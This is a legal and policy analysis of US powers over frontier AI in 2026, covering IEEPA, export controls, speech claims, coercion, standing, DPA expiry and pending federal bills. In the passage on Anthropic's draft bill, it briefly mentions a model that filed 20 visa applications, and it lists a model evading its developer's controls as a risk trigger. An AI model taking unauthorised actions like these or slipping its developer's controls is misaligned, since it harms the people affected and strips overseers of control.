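The Supreme Court clarified IEEPA's limits in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), in which six justices held that the law does not let a president impose tariffs. Trump had relied on the power it gives presidents to "regulate" imports. The majority reasoned that regulating is different from taxing, that Congress grants tariff powers expressly, and that no earlier president had read IEEPA as granting them.

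The ruling does little to weaken the AI measures that rest on IEEPA. According to the majority, the statute lets presidents sanction foreign actors and control Americans engaged in foreign commerce, for instance by prohibiting transactions. A ban on selling Americans' health records to a Chinese company fits well within that power. IEEPA also lets the president demand reports on the transactions it covers, which would support requiring cloud providers to report their foreign customers.

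Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough, and the three dissenters would have exempted foreign affairs from the doctrine. It is unclear how the doctrine applies when a president uses IEEPA for a security measure instead of a tax.

IEEPA would be a poor basis for controlling a model's release within the United States. It covers property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest", and the declared emergency must concern a threat that comes largely from abroad. Frontier developers have foreign investors and customers, so the government could try to argue that almost any model involves a foreign interest. But no president has used IEEPA to license domestic software releases, and the justices treated a similar lack of precedent as a point against Trump's tariffs.

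Congress also barred presidents from using IEEPA to regulate imports or exports of "information or informational materials" in any format. In 2020, two federal judges blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok, largely because the app carries videos and other material that this exception protects.

The exception for informational materials may be the weakest point of the Justice Department's data rule. The department limited the term to "expressive" material, such as publications and films, which leaves out databases of health records or locations. That reading is sensible, because the statute's examples are mostly things people read, watch or listen to. But those examples are not a complete list, and courts no longer have to defer to the department's reading. A data company could argue that "information" has its ordinary meaning, which would include the contents of these databases.

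The Treasury has long applied the exception only to material that already exists at the time of the transaction, so a chatbot's answers may not qualify, because the model writes them after the customer asks. A court might find this distinction artificial for software that sends text to a reader, but no court appears to have ruled on the question for a language model.

### Export controls on a model released at home

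The letter that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which has no equivalent exception. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the legal framework plausible and separates three things the government might be controlling. Model weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. Particular answers, such as working attack code, might count as controlled information. Control over all remote use is the hardest to justify.

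Under three published BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, remote use of software is not an export if the customer does not receive the underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on these opinions. Harvard Law Review adds that BIS's rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States cover source code, which people can read, but not the version of a program that computers run. People can sometimes reconstruct the source code from that version. The government might argue that foreign rivals can similarly copy a model by training on its answers, but it is hard to see why the risk of copying should create a controlled release for a model if it does not for ordinary software.

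On an ordinary reading of the law, Anthropic would have had the better argument. But a court might not decide the case that way, because Congress exempted actions under the Export Control Reform Act from the usual statute for challenging federal agencies. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged the Commerce Department's export restrictions over alleged forced labour. The D.C. Circuit called such claims "essentially a Hail Mary pass" and held that the challenger must show that the department broke a "clear and mandatory" limit in the statute.

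Several of the arguments against the Anthropic letter would struggle under that standard:

- The statute contains no specific ban on controlling remote access, and it lets the Commerce Secretary take other necessary actions that the law does not prohibit.
- The arguments about source code come from BIS's own regulations, and the court doubted that breaking a regulation is enough.
- The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought the existing law fell short. But the court gave no weight to a similar pending bill in the textile case.

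A developer could get a fuller hearing by defying a letter and defending itself against the resulting penalties. The government would then have to persuade a court that serving a customer was an export. But this is not much of a remedy, because the company would risk criminal charges.

Constitutional claims look more promising, because Congress did not clearly bar them. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that a company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond before a president made it sell its wind farms on security grounds. Anthropic got 90 minutes to take down its models and no details of the threat. The government could claim urgency, but that would at most excuse delaying the company's hearing.

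Even a valid export letter does not apply to American customers using a model in the United States. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality, but a developer that could would be able to cut off foreign users and keep serving everyone else. The letter would then be a much weaker way to stop a domestic release.

### Whether a model counts as speech

If releasing a model is speech, a rule that requires permission first is a prior restraint, which courts rarely allow. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, challenged export rules that stopped him from publishing an encryption program. A panel of the federal appeals court in California ruled for him in 1999, but the court withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case. The government then relaxed the rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers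 use it to exchange ideas.

Model weights are harder to classify as speech, since nobody can read billions of numbers and learn an idea from them. A model's answers look more like speech, but it is unclear whose speech they are. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's death, a Florida judge declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

Later disputes over export rules have not settled the question. In 2020, the Second Circuit found that a lawyer who challenged arms-export licensing did not need a licence for what he planned to publish, so it never decided whether the rules were constitutional. In *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2023), a federal judge in the Western District of Texas dismissed claims by a company that wanted to publish designs for 3D-printed guns, but left it free to bring them again.

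A developer might convince a court that the First Amendment applies and still lose. In January 2025 the Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied to a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app, but upheld the law, accepting that protecting Americans' data was a good enough reason for it. Congress had passed that law, however, and courts have less reason to defer to a president acting through a letter.

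### Disclosure, testing and trade secrets

The First Amendment also limits when the government can make a company speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can generally require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the duty has a reasonable purpose and isn't too burdensome. A developer could object to having to publish its estimate of whether its model could cause a catastrophe, because that is closer to an opinion than a fact such as the number of operations in a training run.

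Confidential reports, like those under Biden's 2023 order, are much easier for the government to defend in court than public ones, because companies file many kinds of information with agencies without having to endorse a message in public. If the Trump administration wanted developers to publish more, it would also have to deal with its own earlier arguments. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* points out that Trump's order on state AI laws told the Commerce Department to identify any that may violate the First Amendment by compelling disclosures. A developer's lawyer would certainly quote that instruction, though it doesn't bind a court.

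No order currently makes a developer hand over a model for testing. If one did, the developer could argue that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that hotels must have a chance to get a neutral decision-maker's review before police can punish them for refusing to show their guest records. A testing rule would probably need to give developers a similar chance.

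A developer's claim that the government had taken its trade secrets without payment would be stronger if officials could publish them. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish cigarette ingredients. Confidential testing by officials would take much less from a developer, since the model keeps most of its value if nobody leaks it.

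If a leak did happen, secrecy could also make it harder for the developer to win compensation. Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege* reports that the government defeated a patent and copyright suit over identification software by invoking a national security privilege. The government could raise the same defence against a developer suing over a classified test.

### Terms in government contracts

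Contract terms have a firm legal basis because the government is buying for its own use. An agency that wants a politically neutral chatbot for its staff can ask for one, much as it can ask for one that works in Spanish.

The legal risk grows when a president uses contracts to control what a company does outside those contracts. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government could not make AIDS groups adopt its view of prostitution as a condition of funding. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the D.C. Circuit struck down an order against contractors that permanently replaced striking workers, because it conflicted with federal labour law. Trump's neutrality order applies to the models that agencies buy, so it mostly avoids these problems. The Defense Department's broader measures against Anthropic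 did not avoid them, and a judge set several aside as retaliation.

### When a request becomes a threat

A voluntary programme needs no statute, since officials are free to ask companies for help. It becomes unlawful if officials use threats to get something they could not lawfully order.

The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for the young, reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions, and had police officers visit to ask what they had done about the listed titles. The commission had no power to ban books, but the Supreme Court still found that its actions were censorship, because people do not lightly ignore veiled threats from officials.

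In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously applied the same principle to a New York regulator who had allegedly pressed insurers to stop doing business with the National Rifle Association, a gun rights group. Judges look at the official's wording, the official's power over the company, whether the company felt threatened and whether the official mentioned consequences.

By these standards, the government's dealings with Anthropic look coercive. Officials asked the company to withdraw a model, then imposed a licence requirement and threatened criminal charges. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) quotes the letter that ended the controls on 30 June, in which the Commerce Department kept the right to reconsider them "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Promises that Anthropic made under those terms, such as working with the government on standards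 for future releases, are voluntary only in a thin sense. (Spencer Fane represented an Anthropic customer that sued over the controls.)

The argument that the government coerced the developer is weaker for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI knew what had just happened to Anthropic, but there is no public evidence that an official threatened it, and the company said it was cooperating to get the model to more people sooner. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) asks how voluntary the June order's review can be after the action against Anthropic. A judge would need to know what officials said to the developer that was suing.

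R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* calls the Anthropic directive the mandatory preclearance that the June order had disclaimed. This fairly describes the directive's effect, but the argument would not win a lawsuit, because the order's disclaimer does not limit the Commerce Department's export powers.

*Bantam Books* and *Vullo* protect speech, so a developer would also have to show that releasing a model is speech. If a court treated the release as an ordinary product launch, the developer would need another claim, such as that officials had acted without legal authority. Even a developer that proved coercion might not win damages. The NRA lost its claim for damages in *Vullo* in 2025, when an appeals court held that the law had not been clear enough at the time for the regulator to be personally liable.

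### Whether anyone can review a secret framework

Secrecy alone does not prevent courts from reviewing the June order's framework, since judges can read classified documents in private. They can also require the government to give public reasons. According to Law360's *Drone-Maker Gets Partial Do-Over In Chinese Gov't Ties Suit*, the D.C. Circuit partly reversed a Defense Department win over its listing of a drone maker as a Chinese military company, because the decision had no publicly stated rationale.

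A challenger would find it harder to identify a decision that a court can review. Federal courts normally review only final agency actions that have legal consequences. If the NSA decides that a model is a covered frontier model, the developer can still release it the next day, so the label doesn't change the developer's legal rights. A bank that officials rejected as a trusted partner would at least have lost something useful, but the order contains no criteria for choosing partners, so it would be hard for a judge to decide whether the rejection was improper.

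This could change if officials began attaching consequences to the framework. For instance, if the Commerce Department imposed export controls on a developer because it had refused a review, the developer could challenge the penalty for refusing as well as the export letter. In the lawsuit closest to the framework so far, Protect Democracy is asking only to see the documents.

### Why courts have decided so little

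No developer appears to have sued over the 2023 reporting duty. Complying took little effort, the answers were confidential, and the largest companies had already promised to do similar things. A suit would have drawn attention to whatever the company did not want to report.

A developer has more reason to sue when the government takes its best model off the market, but Anthropic chose to negotiate. It had sued the same administration in March, and a judge had temporarily blocked the Defense Department's measures within weeks. The export controls lasted 18 days, so a lawsuit might not have restored Fable 5 any sooner. The suit could also easily have failed under the D.C. Circuit's narrow standard. Developers also need the Commerce Department's goodwill on other matters, including chips and sales abroad.

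That leaves customers and other outsiders, who must show standing, meaning a concrete injury that the government caused and a court can fix. The one customer known to have sued over the Anthropic controls had an unusually good claim to standing. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, depended on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers who worked from Canada. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company told the court the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential". *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (MLex, 2026) reports that the company also claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the directive exceeded both the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA.

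In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court accepted that plaintiffs can have standing if the government's action harms them through other people's predictable reactions. Anthropic's shutdown of the models was quite predictable, since it couldn't otherwise comply. Plaintiffs could have cited the case if the government had replied that Anthropic, not the Commerce Department, switched the models off.

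A customer who wanted early access to GPT-5.6 would have had a much weaker case. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users whose posts had been removed lost because they could not show that pressure from officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, caused the removals. OpenAI had planned two more weeks of testing anyway, so the customer would have struggled to prove that the government's request caused the wait.

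Government lawyers can also defeat standing by reading a restriction narrowly. In a suit over Trump's sanctions on the International Criminal Court, the ACLU's *Amended Complaint* (2025) argued that the order stopped human rights workers from speaking to the court's prosecutors. The *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) answered that IEEPA's exception for informational materials probably meant that the order did not restrict the workers, and that they could have asked the Treasury for permission. A researcher who feared that an AI rule covered their work could receive the same answer. That would be somewhat reassuring, but it wouldn't lead to a ruling on whether the rule was lawful.

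Cases that do start often end when the government changes its policy. Biden withdrew Trump's TikTok order in 2021 while appeals were under way. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* confirms that Legion dropped its suit after the Commerce Department lifted the Anthropic controls. No judge ruled on Legion's arguments.

Legion might have been able to continue its lawsuit. A defendant usually can't end a case by stopping the disputed conduct if it remains free to start again. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man pursue his case even though the government had taken him off its No Fly List and said it did not expect to put him back. The Commerce Department's assurance about Anthropic's models was weaker, because the department expressly kept open the option of new controls. But Legion had its software back, and a small company has little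 reason to pay for years of litigation to settle a legal question for others.

### The legal footing of each channel

| Channel | Legal footing | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| One-time survey of developers (DPA) | Strong; clear text and decades of similar surveys | Questions with little connection to national defence |
| Continuing reports from developers (DPA) | Fairly strong for training, security and weights | Open-ended questions about safety |
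| Limits on foreign access to personal data (IEEPA) | Strong | The exception for informational materials |
| Reports on foreign cloud customers (IEEPA) | Strong if the Commerce Department finishes a rule | No finished rule to enforce |
| Export controls on access to a model (Export Control Reform Act) | Doubtful on an ordinary reading, but hard to overturn | Lack of a fair hearing; no power over American users in the United States |
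| Compulsory publication or testing | Untested; no current order requires either | Compelled opinions; searches without a chance to object |
| Terms in government contracts | Strong for what agencies buy | Use of contracts to punish a company or control its other business |
| Voluntary review and the September 2026 accord | Strong as long as companies can refuse | Threats that make refusal unrealistic |

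## How long do the requirements last?

The reporting requirement in Biden's 2023 order lasted less than fifteen months. His separate order on foreign access to Americans' data led to a rule that is still in force almost two years after he left office. Trump chose to keep that rule, but it would also have been harder to remove, because the Justice Department had turned the order into a regulation by January 2025. The reporting requirement was still only an instruction to the Commerce Department at that point.

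### How each kind of measure ends

| Measure | Who can end it | Time needed | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare instruction in an order | The president | A day | Biden's instruction to collect reports from developers |
| Final regulation | The agency, usually after new public comments; Congress; a court | Often a year or more, but much less for export and foreign affairs rules | The Justice Department's data rule |
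| Signed contract | Both sides by agreement, or the government alone | Days or weeks, sometimes at a cost | Neutrality terms for language models sold to agencies |
| Voluntary agreement | Either side | A day | Developers' testing agreements with the federal AI testing centre |
| Agency office | The department it belongs to, or Congress | Weeks or months | The testing centre itself |
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house | Often years, unless the statute has an expiry date | The Defense Production Act (DPA) |

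Export rules are easier to remove than some other regulations because they do not have to go through the usual public comment process. In January 2025, Biden's Commerce Department issued a rule on exports of advanced chips and the weights of the most powerful closed models. In May, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

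The data rule depends on the emergency that Trump declared under IEEPA in May 2019, which ends each May unless the president renews it. A president could therefore remove the rule's legal basis within a year, without any rulemaking, by letting the emergency expire.

Contract terms can outlast the order that produced them. If a later president revoked the order on "woke AI", its neutrality terms would stay in existing contracts until agencies amended the contracts or the contracts ended. The terms would probably have little practical effect, because an agency is unlikely to enforce terms from an order the president has revoked.

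OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary agreements with the testing centre outlived the reporting duty Biden imposed, even though such agreements have no legal protection. They lasted because both sides still wanted the tests. A developer that decided testing was a costly delay could stop taking part.

The testing centre has survived too, though with new names and priorities. A draft House bill from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would establish the centre by statute and have the Commerce Secretary appoint its director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A secretary could then no longer simply close the centre, but would still choose who runs it, and Congress would still have to fund it.

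### The Defense Production Act is about to expire

The DPA has always had an expiry date. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). It has also let most of the Act lapse twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025.

Recent renewals have been short. After the Act lapsed in 2025, Congress extended it to 30 January 2026 and then to 30 September. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a draft stopgap funding act, moved the date to 11 December 2026. Trump signed the stopgap in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, and the final version appears to include the same extension. Congress does not appear to have passed a longer extension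 by early December.

The power to demand information from companies is among the Defense Production Act powers that expire. If the Act lapsed, BIS could not compel developers to answer another survey like the one in January 2024. The June 2026 review, export controls and the data rule do not rely on the Act, so a lapse would not affect them.

A few parts of the DPA are permanent. One lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. This might help developers that wanted to slow down together, since competitors who agree to limit their output usually risk breaking antitrust law.

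H.R. 7688 would renew the expiring powers for longer, until 30 September 2031. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) noted in August that nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

The bill would also narrow the president's power to make companies put government orders first. The president could use it only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. If the bill had been law in February, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic, he would probably have had to tie the threat to one of those situations. Presidents keep dozens of national emergencies open at once, so one of them might have applied.

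The stopgap also extended the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to 11 December. Officials cited that act in October when they withheld the names of trusted partners.

### What Congress might pass instead

Members of both houses have introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of the eleven, probably the FRONTIER Act, would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits.

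Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with cosponsors from both parties. He drew it from the broader Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The bill's duties grow with a developer's size, according to the sponsors' summary in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026).

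The SAFE AI Act is still only an outline, which three House members from both parties released on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Less is public about the MONITOR Act, which appears to be the House bill of 25 June described in PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

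Anthropic's draft became public when Politico obtained it in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. In the table, "none known" means neither the sponsors' summaries nor press reports mention such a provision.

| | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Introduced in July | Outline only | Apparently introduced in June | Not introduced |
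| Who evaluates | Independent auditors | Outside reviewers | None known | Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department |
| Approval before release | None known | None known | None known | No general requirement |
| Power to block | None known | Emergency power over models that pose a serious and immediate danger | None known | Only for certain imminent, catastrophic risks |
| Reporting | Serious safety incidents | Incidents | Dangerous capabilities | Evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours |
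| State law | Uniform national standards | States may go further | None known | Overrides some state laws |

None of the four appears to make companies get approval before every release, as drug makers must. They differ more on when the government could stop a model. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

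California's SB 53 uses similar figures in its definition of catastrophic risk, which determines the dangers a company must plan for. Anthropic's draft would instead use them to decide when officials may act, so a model that seemed likely to cause $500 million in damage could stay on the market.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. That is plausible, because the Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline in June without proving a risk of this size. But the department used an export control of doubtful legality, and a narrower power that clearly covers domestic releases could be more reliable. The effect would depend largely on whether the new law left the export powers in place.

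Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who wanted to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. The draft's 72-hour deadline applies to risks that evaluators find, not to incidents that companies discover. That rule alone would not have required Anthropic to report the 20 visa applications its model filed.

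Senators were negotiating a separate bill in September. It would have overridden state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary could also have asked developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Gold, in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026), called the bill the most likely route to action in 2026 but reported disputes over how far it should go. Nothing appears to have passed by early December.

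### The dispute over state laws

The effect on state law may be the hardest point to settle. Three states have passed safety laws for frontier developers, according to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. The Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and DLA Piper thought its wording could cover all three laws.

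For that reason, Bullock (2026) judged in *Congress Should Do Something* that the draft would do more harm than good as written, despite calling it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety. In September, ARI (2026), Consumer Reports and other groups asked Senate leaders for mandatory federal standards and independent audits, with states free to add to them.

The case for a single national standard is strongest where state laws require different versions of the same document. Reporting one incident on three forms with three deadlines adds little safety. But Congress could fix that by letting developers file one report that meets all the requirements, while still letting states regulate dangers that the federal law leaves out.

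### What the companies want

OpenAI wants Congress to set national security standards for AI that replace the states' separate laws. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has proposed starting with the states. California, New York, Illinois and others would pass similar laws, and Congress would then adopt the common version nationwide, according to Gao. This would give Congress a tested text, but it would also let a company that is active in state politics influence the federal law before Congress starts work on it.

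OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law includes evaluations of severe risks, transparency reports, outside audits and conditions on government purchases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that these measures rely on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. Even if Congress required audits next year, auditors would still need reliable methods to carry them out.

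Anthropic supports mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models. In August it opposed overriding state safety laws unless the federal law was at least as strong. Some readers thought its October draft bill broke that condition, and Anthropic responded that the wording was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

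Google prefers a lighter arrangement in which an independent body, supported by industry and overseen by the federal government, would verify voluntary safety audits, while Congress would update existing laws on matters like child safety and copyright. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have campaigned together against early restrictions on open-weight models. They argue that open models increase competition and help defenders find security flaws. This argument also suits their businesses. Nvidia, for instance, sells chips to anyone who wants to run such models.

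### Does AI change too quickly for a statute?

Duball reported after the September accord that Trump opposes federal AI legislation. At the same time, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in a House AI task force report that was less than two years old. People who prefer executive orders to legislation can also point to how quickly Trump's agencies finished the August framework.

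But a statute doesn't have to contain the technical details. Congress could require developers to report incidents and accept audits, and tell an agency to update the thresholds and tests. Jacobs says her bill is designed to adapt this way. Obernolte, who led the task force, evidently still thinks legislation is worthwhile, since he sponsored the FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns that AI could go from an interesting toy to the equivalent of a country of geniuses in the years Congress needs to pass a law. That is a good reason to use orders in the meantime, but also a reason for Congress to start early.

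### What the new Congress could change

Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Any bill the current Congress has not passed by then dies, so sponsors would have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act and the long DPA renewal. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, which gives the Republican minority influence over them before Trump decides whether to sign.

The new majority can use some of its powers without Trump's signature. The law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. Committees could demand the secret August framework, the Commerce Department's letters to Anthropic, or developers' records of what officials asked them to do. The administration might fight these demands in court for months or years. Developers have less legal ground to refuse, and their records would cover many of the same events.

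The Super Intelligence Force is due to finish around 12 February. If it recommends legislation, more Republicans might support a bill. It could instead advise Trump to make incident reporting compulsory by executive order. The DPA is the most obvious statute to base that order on, so the plan could depend on whether Congress has renewed it.

Trump could veto a new safety statute or a law limiting the government's power over releases, and he seems willing to do so. In November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, which would require support from many Republicans.

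Congress has a better chance of enacting AI rules if it attaches them to a bill that Trump or his party badly needs. The only veto Congress overrode in his first term was of the annual defence bill, in January 2021, and that bill also wrote a definition of AI into federal law. Trump also needs Congress to renew the Defense Production Act and override state AI laws, neither of which he can achieve with a veto. Democrats could offer him a limited national standard in return for mandatory audits and incident reports, though many of their allies would object to giving up any state protections.
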